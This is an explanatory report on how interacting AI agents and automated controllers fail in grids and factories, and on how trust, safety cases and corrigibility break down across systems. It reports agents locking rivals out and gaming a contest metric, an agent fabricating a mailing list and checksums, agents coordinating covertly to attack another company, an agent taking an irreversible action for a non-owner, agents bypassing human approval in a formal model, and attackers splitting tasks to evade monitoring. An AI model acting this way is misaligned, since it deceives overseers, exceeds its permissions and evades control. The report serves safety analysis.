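This is encouraging, because Hammond and colleagues had warned that conflict could get worse as agents became more capable. But Anthropic does not think capability alone explains the improvement. Agents using its most capable models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, so a lot could go wrong before the truce. All three agents were also copies of one model, which may have helped them understand each other. A Mythos 5 agent might have less success with an older agent from another company.

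A truce may not be what the owners want, either. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers gave up their tasks. One agent looked for a way of measuring speed that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The contest ended the fight, but it left two of the three instructions unfulfilled, and the agents chose which two. On the feeder, a similar deal could lead the depot's system to leave half its vans uncharged without the owner knowing until morning.

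### How an invented list became a fact

Agents can also cause trouble when they cooperate. Gradient Institute uses a case from AI Village, a public project in which language-model agents work towards a shared goal over several weeks. In 2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes what happened:

1. One agent, based on OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told a second agent to look it up.
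2. The second agent took this as an instruction to create a file. The file was empty, but its name included the words "Mailing-List-Export-93".
3. The other agents found the file and concluded that the list had existed and that its contents had been lost.
4. All four tried to recover the list for four days, working two hours a day. People told them repeatedly that it had never existed.
5. One agent eventually "rebuilt" the list from its own mailbox. It contained the other agents and the project's help desk.

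The claim became harder to question at each handoff. It began as one agent's statement, which the others could have checked, and then became a file, which looked like evidence. The agents also wrote it into their memories, so they still had it when they resumed work the next day. According to a timeline by AI Digest, o3 also reported checksums (codes used to verify a file's contents) for files that did not exist.

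Repetition made the claim look better supported than it was. Suppose an agent is three times as likely to report the list if it exists as if it doesn't. Four independent reports would multiply the odds that the list exists by 81 (3⁴), but if three of the agents are only repeating the first, the four reports should multiply the odds by only 3. An agent that reads all four reports can't easily tell whether they are independent.

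Gradient Institute suggests using different models to avoid shared blind spots. The four agents here ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that did not help. A fixed format for handoffs, which it also suggests, would probably have worked better. If the first agent had been required to give the file's location and the number of entries, the second could have reported that there was no such file. Gradient Institute also recommends saving earlier states of the system, so that operators can return the agents to a point before the error. Here, the saved states would have had to include the agents' memories.

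These were models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. In Anthropic's tests, newer Claude models were better at working out which of their sources was lying. But no one was lying about the mailing list. In a factory, one agent might mistakenly record that a worn valve had been replaced. A second might then postpone the valve's inspection, and a third could take the delay as a sign that the valve was in good condition. But somebody can go and look at the valve, which would settle the matter as long as the agents accepted the correction.

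### What carries over to industrial plant?

None of Anthropic's agents controlled physical equipment. Software agents can copy files, start programs and easily try again, while industrial equipment is slower and usually has more protection. Whether the results apply to industrial equipment depends on which of these differences would have prevented the failure.

Narrower permissions would have prevented some of it. In the experiment with conflicting tasks, the agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. An agent that schedules furnaces doesn't need that kind of control over the agent that orders raw materials. But narrow permissions don't resolve a conflict over something both agents are allowed to change. If two agents can set the furnace schedule, they can keep overwriting each other's changes without breaking a rule, as the two xApps did with the radio capacity.

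Permissions also don't guarantee that agents will stay separate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently during a cybersecurity test coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Agents that run on slow language models can still act quickly by setting up programs to act for them. A model may take seconds to answer, as in the ring-road experiment, where the simulation had to wait for the drivers' decisions. The final stages of the Iberian blackout would have been too fast for such an agent to take part in. But the agents that flooded the job queue set up programs that kept sending requests, and those programs ran much faster than the model could. On a plant's network, a similar flood could delay measurements for controllers that had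 nothing to do with the agents, and a delay can make a stable group of controllers unstable.

Many machines also have interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. A press with an interlock won't close while its guard is open, even if an agent commands it to. Interlocks protect against a single dangerous command, but much less against a series of permitted ones, as when two agents repeatedly start and stop a pump within its limits until the motor wears out. They also don't protect against a high electricity price or a false maintenance record.

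Physical processes can slow a conflict between agents, but they can also make the damage harder to undo. A furnace takes hours to heat up, so two agents that disagree about its temperature can't change it back and forth as quickly as the programming agents can change a line of code. But nobody can restore a batch of glass that has set in the furnace the way they can restore a ruined file from a copy.

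For now, there are few opportunities for such failures. Gradient Institute consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and found that by mid-2026 few organisations had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Programming was the main exception. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. Even without a deliberate connection, agents in the same organisation could interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

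### Tests on simulated grids

Researchers have started to test language models in settings closer to industrial control. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulated 30 customers who could both use and produce electricity. Each had to decide whether to cut demand when the grid was under strain. A language model wrote requests to some of them.

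The customers' decisions came mainly from a formula because language models, when they made the decisions directly, agreed to cut demand almost every time, whatever the conditions on the grid. A simulation that used them to represent the public would therefore lead an operator to greatly overestimate how often customers would cut demand. With the formula, 33.3% of customers cut their demand after carefully structured requests, compared with 28.0% without requests and 27.0% after free-form ones. These rates are averages over ten rounds, so the gain from structured requests over no requests is about 16 decisions in 300, which could easily be due to chance.

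A second study, *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), simulated a feeder with 40 such customers. The controller had to keep the power drawn from the main grid below 1.1 megawatts and the voltage above 95% of its normal level. The language model could recommend a planning method and wrote the messages to customers, but it never set the power directly. Ordinary code turned the plan into a schedule and calculated the effect on the feeder.

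The four planning methods were fixing the whole schedule in advance, revising it after each step, dividing the work by area, and comparing several complete schedules. Comparing schedules gave the best result in all five runs under normal conditions. Under a wider range of conditions, the best method varied, partly because some methods took too long to meet the deadline. De Curtò and de Zarzà trained a statistical model to choose between the methods. The best version's choices scored on average 29.0 points below the best possible choices. A simple rule based on the deadline averaged 28.7 points below them, so the trained model had no advantage.

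To test what happens when the controller pursues the wrong goal, the researchers secretly replaced its objective but left its planning method the same. An automatic check compared the method the controller had declared with the one it used and found that they matched every time, even though the total shortfall in voltage rose to 2.68 times its previous level. The problem became visible only when a separate simulation calculated the voltage on the line.

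## When should one system trust another's identity, data and commands?

Two systems that exchange thousands of messages a day have to rely on most of them without checking, because nobody can send a person to look at every valve. That reliance is justified only as far as evidence supports it, and the evidence needed depends on what the receiver is trusting.

Suppose the battery on the feeder sends the depot a message at five o'clock. It reports that the battery is half full, promises 400 kilowatts from six until eight, and tells the depot to start charging its vans at six. Before acting, the depot's system needs answers to four questions:

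- Who sent this?
- May the sender order it?
- Is it true?
- Will the sender do what it promises?

The message's valid digital signature shows that it came from the battery's control system and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the reading is correct, and this battery is empty but has a worn sensor that gives a false reading. The signature also doesn't show that the battery's owner is allowed to set the depot's timetable, or that the battery will still supply the depot if the price jumps at six. The depot can therefore be certain who sent the message and still overload the line when it starts charging at six.

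### Machine identity and signatures

To sign a message, a device combines it with a private key, a secret number that no other device holds. The receiver checks the result with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the message. A certificate from an authority that both sides accept states which device the key belongs to. A time stamp inside the message lets the receiver reject an old copy that someone recorded and resent.

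According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most networks that control physical equipment run without authentication or encryption. An intruder who reaches such a network can pose as a legitimate device and send commands. MeriTalk, citing separate CISA guidance from February 2026, reports that secure versions of the common industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades.

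CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, energy and other sectors about why they don't use secure operational technology (OT) protocols, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises their answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the original component. Signing messages also takes time, and some protection messages on a power grid have to arrive within 3 milliseconds. Operators also worry that a certificate will expire unnoticed and equipment will then reject a critical safety message. This could easily happen because one team often runs the devices while another manages the certificates.

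Some of the reluctance comes from confusing signing with encryption, which hides a message's content. CISA considers signing more important than encryption for industrial equipment. A signed message can remain readable, so an expired certificate doesn't have to stop the plant. If a device is too old to sign messages, the operator can put a gateway in front of it to sign them, but messages between the gateway and the device remain unprotected.

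### Permission to give orders

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of language-model agents. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, and each had a human owner. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting the whole email account. It asked for confirmation twice, then reset the account and lost access to its mail. The confirmations didn't prevent this because Ash asked the researcher instead of its owner.

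Shapira and colleagues gave the agents unusually broad access and did not follow the software's security advice against letting several people use one agent. They were looking for possible failures, so the study can't show how often an agent with normal restrictions would obey the wrong person.

The usual protection is to give each system only the permissions its task requires. CISA suggests setting these for individual data points inside a controller. On the feeder, the depot could let the battery read the depot's charging timetable but not change it. The instruction to start at six would then be a request, which the depot's software could refuse. A supplier that maintains equipment remotely could have access only during an agreed period. CISA also insists that operators be able to bypass these limits in an emergency, because locking them out could itself be dangerous.

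Permissions can change while a job is under way. Gradient Institute gives the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit that negotiates for several days. Its owner realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. One of Amazon's Enactors failed in the same way when it checked a plan's age once and was then delayed. The purchasing agent should check its authority again immediately before it commits.

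Delegation creates a similar problem. When one agent passes a task to another, the receiving agent tends to treat it as already approved. A request that nobody authorised can therefore look official after two or three handoffs, unless each agent checks it against what the owner allowed.

### Checking whether data is true

Some connected vehicles broadcast signed messages giving their position, speed and braking ten times a second. Medam (2026) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* that a vehicle with genuine credentials and a faulty sensor can broadcast a false position that passes every cryptographic check. The receiving car can compare the message with its own radar and cameras. But ignoring a real braking alert may be as dangerous as obeying a false one, so Medam proposes sending doubtful cases to a roadside computer that combines the views of several vehicles.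 Nobody has yet tested this design in an experiment.

Physical laws provide another check. The level in a water tank has to match the flows in and out:

A × (change in level) = water in − water out

Here A is the area of the tank's base. Suppose A is 10 square metres, and the meters show 60 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 30 flowing out. The level should rise by 5 centimetres a minute, or half a metre in ten minutes. If the level sensor shows no change after ten minutes, either the tank is leaking or at least one of the three instruments is wrong, but the equation doesn't show which.

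*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested relations like this one on recordings from a small working water-treatment plant. Software had derived the relations from data on normal operation. Five of them detected 12 of the 35 attacks, and nine detected 20. The relations rejected none of 25 sets of honest data from three test systems, so a failed check was a good reason for suspicion. Passing was weak evidence that the data was true, because the relations missed many attacks.

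A plant can check only what it has meters for. Nijsse and colleagues also note that a change small enough to resemble normal variation will pass the check. An attacker who knows the equations can invent readings that satisfy them. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes research in which false data of this kind persisted for long periods in water networks, even though the attacker needed to know only about the sensors under attack.

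An independent sensor makes such an attack harder. The depot could request readings from the meter where the battery joins the feeder. If the battery holds 2,000 kilowatt-hours and has delivered 1,950 since its last full charge, it can't be half full. With this check, the depot can detect the worn sensor without access to the battery's software.

A receiver then has to decide whether to reject only the false report or also to trust its sender less. *CATS* (2025) divides research on vehicle networks into systems that rate the sender and systems that test the data. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) shows how combining the two can go wrong. Its method compares the distance a vehicle claims with the distance estimated from its radio signal. In an early version, failing this test lowered the sender's trust score, but radio noise made honest reports fail too, so honest vehicles lost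 trust. The final version drops the report without penalising the sender.

Even a low error rate can cause this problem when messages are frequent. If noise makes 1% of honest messages fail, an honest car that sends ten messages a second fails about once every ten seconds.

### Scoring a record of past behaviour

At five o'clock, no sensor can show whether the battery will deliver power at six. The depot can look at how often the battery has kept its promises, and a reputation score turns that record into a number. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a well-known method that Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. It starts every source with one notional success and one notional failure. With s correct reports and f wrong ones, the score is

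(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A new source scores 1/2, and one correct report raises this to only 2/3. A battery that has made 98 correct reports and 2 wrong ones scores 99/102, or about 0.97.

A source with 32 correct reports and none wrong gets the same score as one with 98 correct and two wrong, because 33/34 equals 99/102. But its record is about a third as long, and the uncertainty around its score is about 1.7 times as large. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) therefore treat the level of a reputation and the depth of the record behind it as separate quantities.

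Even a long record can mislead if the source changes. Suppose the battery's supplier installs new software, and half of the battery's reports are wrong from then on. The score needs 58 more reports to fall from 0.97 to 0.8, because the old successes still count. A score based on only the last 20 reports would fall to 0.5 after 20 new ones, but an unreliable source could erase a bad record just as quickly. Starting a new score with each software version would be better. That requires an identity that covers the code as well as the device, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that researchers have not fully solved how to link user, code and responsibility in a way that others can verify.

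A source can also be honest about small matters and dishonest about large ones, which *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) calls a value-imbalance attack. If the battery's 98 correct reports each concerned 10 euros and its 2 wrong ones each concerned 10,000 euros, it was right about less than 5% of the money at stake. The same imbalance can arise unintentionally, as when a sensor builds up an excellent score in ordinary weather and then fails in a storm, when accurate readings matter most to the grid. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) recommends giving more weight to recent and important evidence, but this cannot prevent the first expensive failure.

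Gatta and colleagues model when an owner would profit from such a failure. In simplified form, cheating pays if

one-off gain > (future profit with the old identity − future profit after starting again) + cost of starting again + any deposit lost

Suppose an agent expects 50,000 euros of future profit if it keeps its good reputation and 45,000 euros if it starts again, and a new identity costs 100 euros. Cheating then pays whenever it brings in more than 5,100 euros. A good reputation can increase the incentive to cheat, because customers entrust larger jobs to an agent with a high score. A deposit of 10,000 euros would raise the threshold to 15,100 euros, but it would also make honest business more expensive.

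Identities that are easy to create cause trouble even without a large one-off gain. A source with 10 correct reports and 40 wrong ones scores 0.21, but it can return under a new name with a score of 0.5. One owner can also create many identities and use them to rate each other highly, which is known as a Sybil attack. A common defence is to discard ratings that differ too much from the majority. If 60 false identities praise a seller that 40 real customers complain about, this defence discards the real customers' ratings.

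In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found such manipulation in a public reputation registry for AI agents, which runs on three blockchains (databases that no single company controls). By mid-May 2026, a few months after its launch, the registry listed more than 170,000 agents. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers on each blockchain as coordinated false identities. Removing those reviewers' feedback left between 16% and 87% of the rated agents with no valid reviews. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents. Some flags may be mistaken because they are based on patterns of behaviour, but a score that costs a few cents to fake is still poor evidence.

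### Why more suspicion is not always better

Data, promises and reputations can all mislead, but two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that simply making systems more suspicious would replace one failure with another.

In the first, a language-model agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world. One scout sent false reports at a fixed rate, without the agent being warned. The scouts' areas overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of false reports, accuracy in the routing task fell to 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

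The second experiment tested whether groups of four agents could combine what they knew. The agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while those favouring the better one were spread among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time in 400 trials. Groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

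Suspicion can lead a group of agents to a worse decision. Suppose four agents have to choose between two pumps. All four know the same two advantages of pump A, and each knows a different advantage of pump B. If the advantages matter equally, pump B is better by four to two, but each agent alone knows of two for A and one for B. If every agent ignores claims that no other agent confirms, the group gets some protection against a dishonest agent, but it also discards all four advantages of pump B and chooses A.

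Anthropic concludes that no single level of suspicion can solve both problems, though it did not test this by making the same agents more or less suspicious. Agents also often kept their own facts to themselves or gave up once the others seemed to agree, which caused some of the groups' failures. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so better judgement can improve both results at once.

One practical improvement is to distinguish reports that other agents contradict from those they merely can't confirm. A contradicted report should count for less until somebody resolves the conflict. When a decision depends on something only one agent could know, the group should check that agent's report before dismissing it, for example by reading a second meter in a factory.

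### One owner, shared rules or an open environment

The checks that are possible depend on who controls the other system. Gradient Institute distinguishes three settings.

| Setting | Basis for trust | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | The owner knows where every agent came from and can inspect it | Fixed message formats, narrow permissions, complete logs |
| Several owners under shared rules | All owners accept common terms and use common infrastructure | Shared identities, agreed definitions, signed records, time to cancel a deal |
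| Open environment | Each side relies only on what it can verify | Few tools, spending limits, treating every message as untrusted |

Gradient Institute's framework is for language-model agents, and the institute does not claim that it fits other kinds of AI. Who can inspect or stop a system matters for learned controllers too, but some of the framework's controls, such as filtering instructions out of text, would be of little use for them.

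A factory is usually closest to the one-owner setting. Its owner can require suppliers to announce software updates, start a new reputation score after each update, install a second level sensor and switch off a machine that misbehaves. Gradient Institute warns that companies may wrongly assume they are in this setting. If the factory's maintenance agent emails a parts supplier whose replies come from another agent, the factory depends on a system it can't inspect, even though nothing on site has changed.

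A power grid is a better example of several owners operating under shared rules. One of Gradient Institute's examples is the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, where Tesla's software bids in an electricity market. A grid operator can tie each battery's identity to a physical connection, so an owner can't register batteries that don't exist. Meters then show whether each battery delivered what its owner promised, and the market's rules can impose a penalty if it didn't.

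Shared rules also have to define terms. In Gradient Institute's example, a buyer's agent sends a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags on 7 March. The supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The message is genuine, correctly formatted and from an authorised buyer, but it still causes the wrong delivery. On a grid, "400 kilowatts available" could mean for the next five minutes or for the whole evening.

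When something goes wrong, each owner has only its own records. Gradient Institute recommends that owners sign these records and keep them in a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. A signature would stop the owner from changing its account later, but it would not prove that the battery delivered its power. Common rules may still leave important facts hidden, such as the fact that separately owned batteries in Australia share bidding software.

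Systems have the least basis for trust in an open supply chain. Suppose a factory needs a rare valve, and its purchasing agent finds an unknown seller with a score of 0.97. Gradient Institute advises assuming that any unknown party may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. The factory could limit what its agent may spend, prevent the agent from following instructions in the seller's messages, and withhold payment until an engineer has inspected the valve. A small trial order would be only limited evidence of honesty, because a dishonest seller can fill small orders perfectly and cheat on a large one.

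The factory could also let its agent deal only with sellers that have adopted a voluntary identity standard, so that somebody is answerable for each agent. This would help against false identities, but Gradient Institute describes the necessary registries as largely immature. For a part that could injure somebody if it failed, buying from an approved list is probably still better.

### What operators do when systems agree or disagree

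Research on conventional automation has found that human operators can trust it too much or too little. They miss problems that an automated aid fails to report, and they start ignoring alarms after too many false ones. Most of this research concerns one person using one aid, and there is little direct evidence about operators who supervise several AI systems at once.

When systems agree, operators could rely on them too much. If two systems report that a tank is safe, an operator may treat the second report as confirmation, but it adds almost nothing if both systems use the same sensor or share a flaw.

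Two systems could disagree so often that the operator would probably stop investigating their disagreements. Suppose two fault detectors each make 1,000 judgements a day, and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. They will disagree about 20 times a day, so if the plant has one real fault a month, the operator will see roughly 600 disagreements for each fault.

Asking people to review more decisions won't necessarily help, because agents can act faster than people can check. Gradient Institute recommends keeping human review for actions with serious consequences, such as a large purchase. The operator also needs to see what each system based its answer on. If the screen showed that both reports about the tank came from one level sensor, the operator would know to look at the flow meters.

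## Why does approving each system separately not assure the whole?

A signature or a second meter can be enough to justify relying on one message, but approving a system for years of use takes far more evidence. Suppliers of safety-critical equipment usually present that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the system's surroundings, so a change in them can make the safety case unsound even if the system stays the same.

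### What a safety case assumes about the neighbours

Suppose the supplier of the feeder's battery argues that the battery will keep the line's voltage within its limits. As evidence, the supplier runs the battery's software against two years of recorded demand from similar lines, and the voltage never leaves the limits. Recorded demand stays the same whatever the battery does, so these tests assume that the battery's neighbours don't react to it. The safety case may never mention this assumption.

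The depot then installs a charging system that learns. The vans charge faster when the voltage is high, and the system learns that the voltage rises whenever the battery discharges, so it starts charging them at those moments. The battery now causes some of the demand it responds to. If the battery's software retrains every month on recent data, it will adapt to the depot, and the depot's system will adapt in turn. After half a year, both could be operating in conditions that neither supplier tested, although nobody has installed a new version of either product.

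Writing the assumptions down helps, but it can lead to circular reasoning. The battery's supplier might guarantee a steady voltage as long as the depot changes its demand slowly, and the depot's supplier might guarantee slow changes as long as the voltage is steady. An assessor could wrongly conclude that the pair is safe, even though each guarantee depends on the other. A fault elsewhere on the grid that disturbs the voltage for a few seconds could leave the voltage swinging and the depot's demand jumping about. Neither condition would then hold, so neither guarantee would apply.

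To break the circle, at least one supplier has to promise something that doesn't depend on the other. The depot's supplier could promise that demand will change slowly for a minute after the voltage becomes unsteady, which would give the battery time to steady it. Engineers can check this promise against the written rules of a conventional controller, but for a learned controller they need extensive tests or a separate device that limits its output.

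### Agents that accept oversight alone but not together

Human control over AI agents can depend on the same kind of circular condition. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible on their own may not be corrigible as a group.

They start from a model of a single agent that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. It has the same goals as the person, but it doesn't know whether the action would help or harm. In this model, the agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting at once or switching itself off.

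Suppose an agent estimates a 60% chance that an action will gain 10 euros and a 40% chance that it will lose 10. Acting at once is worth 2 euros on average. Waiting for a person to approve or block the action is worth 6 euros if the person always decides correctly, because the person will block it when it would lose money. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is still worth 4 euros. But if the agent estimates a 90% chance of a gain, acting is worth 8 euros and waiting for the same person is worth only 7, so the agent acts.

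The full model describes the agent's belief about the action's value as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person's tendency to make mistakes is β, which is close to 0 for someone who is nearly always right. The agent is corrigible if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

so it waits when it is uncertain enough compared with how often it expects the person to be wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control one advertising campaign for the same company. A manager can approve or stop each campaign, but an agent can also launch its campaign without asking. Both σ and β are 1, so the limit for μ is 0.5. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's, so it would wait if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget between them, and the profit is 40% of what the first would have earned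 alone plus 60% of what the second would have.

The table gives the profit that each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects slightly more from acting (0.41) than from waiting (0.39), so it acts. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Agent 1 keeps acting because it now expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting. Both agents bypass the manager, although each would have expected a better result if both had waited. They do this because waiting lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which each expects to lose money.

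The formula for one agent also explains this result. Once agent 2 acts, agent 1's choice changes the profit by

(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the profits of the two campaigns when each runs alone. Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.16. The agent was just inside the limit when it was alone, and now it is far outside.

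If the profits simply added up, agent 1's choice would change the total by u₁ whatever agent 2 did, and the limit would stay at 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents always form a corrigible group in this special case. But a small departure from it can break the guarantee. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own campaign now expects 0.55, which is above the limit, so it stops waiting. On the feeder, the value of charging at full power depends on whether the battery is also using the line, so the special case is unlikely to apply.

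The proof depends on the human manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting could never leave an agent worse off. The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, and can override the manager, which a hard-wired switch would prevent. It therefore proves that testing each agent's corrigibility separately isn't sufficient, but it can't be used to estimate how often real agents would behave this way.

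An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with two owners. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to the world's undersea cables, and each can act at once or wait to consult its government. If both wait, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing the same as the other, so its choice depends on what it predicts the other will do. Testing one system with the other switched off would show only that it waits.

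Experiments with language models also suggest that good behaviour in each agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams were better at reaching business goals but followed the developer's rules of conduct less closely. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a task lost sight of ethical limits on the whole task, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't.

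An attacker can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless. Anderson describes a hacking group that did this in a spying campaign, giving the tasks to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was visible only when the tasks were considered together. Developers' safety reports on new models rarely include tests of several AI systems interacting. The only ones Anderson found were some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition.

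### How much testing would be enough?

Testing the systems together, the obvious remedy, could take years. Twenty systems form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 groups of three (20 × 19 × 18 / 6). At one test a day, the pairs would take about six months and the groups of three more than three years.

Even then, the tests could miss the problem. Suppose the 20 systems are batteries that each correct half of the voltage error they measure, with no delay. The voltage would settle with any two or three of them running together, so all 1,330 tests would pass, but with any four it would keep swinging for ever.

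Engineers can reduce the number of tests by showing that some systems aren't coupled. If the 20 systems fall into four separate groups of five, only 40 pairs and 40 groups of three remain to be tested. This reduction is valid only if the engineers haven't missed a coupling, and a shared price or a shared AI model is easy to overlook. Engineers could also test all 20 systems at once, but that covers only the normal arrangement. If each system can be on or off, there are more than a million others.

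Another option is to run the whole installation and count failures. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. An operator therefore needs about 30 million hours without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once per 10 million hours on average.

| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time at one site | Time at 1,000 sites |
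|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

One failure during the trial would raise the second requirement from 30 million hours to about 47 million, or 5.4 years at 1,000 sites. The failure rate in the last row is close to what Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, considers necessary for safety-critical systems, though he adds that AI components alone can't currently guarantee a rate that low.

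Operating hours can be added together only if they come from the same combination of systems. If suppliers update their software every month, 1,000 sites accumulate 730,000 hours on each version. That supports a limit of one failure in about 240,000 hours, which is roughly 40 times weaker than one in 10 million. Adding a neighbouring system has the same effect as an update, because the earlier hours come from a line without it. If the 1,000 sites have 50 different combinations of neighbouring systems, 3.4 years of operation yields an average of about 600,000 hours per combination.

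Evidence gathered before a change can still be useful afterwards. If an update alters only the colours on a screen, an engineer can explain why the earlier operating hours still count. This is much harder after retraining a learned controller, because its response could have changed under any conditions, including rare ones in which the new version hasn't yet operated. Operating hours are also poor evidence about conditions they didn't include, so even thirty million hours in calm weather would be poor evidence of how a system behaves in storms.

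Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates gives their joint failure rate only if they fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which three AI agents sorted cases together. The agents made joint errors 3.53 times as often as independent agents would have, and 57.2% of the errors occurred when the agents agreed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also compares existing tools for monitoring and restricting agents. Each works on one agent or one exchange, and none certifies a combined system.

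### Finding the cause when every part met its specification

Suppose the feeder can carry 1,000 kilowatts, and the network company has allowed the depot, the battery and the factory to draw up to 400 kilowatts each. The total of 1,200 is above the feeder's limit, but network companies often accept this because customers seldom reach their maximum at the same time. One night the price drops, all three draw 400 kilowatts, and the feeder disconnects.

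If any one of the three systems had been absent, the load would have been 800 kilowatts and the line would have stayed on. An investigator who asks which system could have prevented the failure will therefore find that all three are causes in the same sense, although each operated within its agreement. The network company's assumption was also a cause. It was reasonable when people switched equipment on at different times, but software that follows the price made it false.

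An investigation like this has to establish what each system measured, what it did, and which software version it was running. It also needs the voltage and load on the line, which may not be in anyone's log. If one system reacts to another within a second but their clocks differ by two seconds, the logs can show the reaction before its cause. Missing recordings and imprecise clocks left similar questions open after the Iberian blackout, although that case involved conventional automation.

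Al-Refai and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter, with a record of changes to each agent's instructions and memory. After an interaction failure, these records would help only if the investigator could see all of them together.

Suppliers have commercial reasons to refuse. A model's design is valuable, and a rival who knew how the battery bids could exploit it. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure operators increasingly depend on models that vendors control and operators can't inspect. Existing security frameworks give operators little guidance on managing these models, and it can be unclear whether the vendor or the operator should respond when something goes wrong. On the feeder, the depot owner's contract may allow an audit of its own charging system, but the owner has no contract with the battery's supplier.

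Repair is also difficult because no part is broken. A supplier has to fix a defective product, but when every product works as promised, each supplier can reasonably suggest that another supplier change theirs.

### What assurance guidance asks for

Safety engineers have recognised this problem in their guidance. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Controlling interactions with other systems*, from a research centre at the University of York, sets two objectives for anyone who assures a robot or another autonomous system:

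- Identify how its interactions with other systems could lead to unsafe behaviour.
- Manage those interactions so that they don't.

The guidance covers interactions with manually controlled equipment as well as other autonomous systems. Under it, the battery's supplier would add the depot and the factory to the safety case and explain why their reactions can't make the battery unsafe. The supplier can do some of this by testing the battery with simulated neighbours that respond to it, but can't stop the depot from buying different software later. If all three suppliers followed the guidance, each would analyse the same interactions on the feeder using its own assumptions about the other two products.

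Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the combined system. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, from the IET, a professional body for engineers, recommends making this responsibility clear, particularly when several organisations develop a system together. It also warns that nobody can be confident in a system's safety without understanding its emergent properties, which arise from the interaction of its parts. Discovering such a property late is expensive because early design decisions commit much of a system's lifetime cost. Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems* adds that control has to continue after design, through management and during operation.

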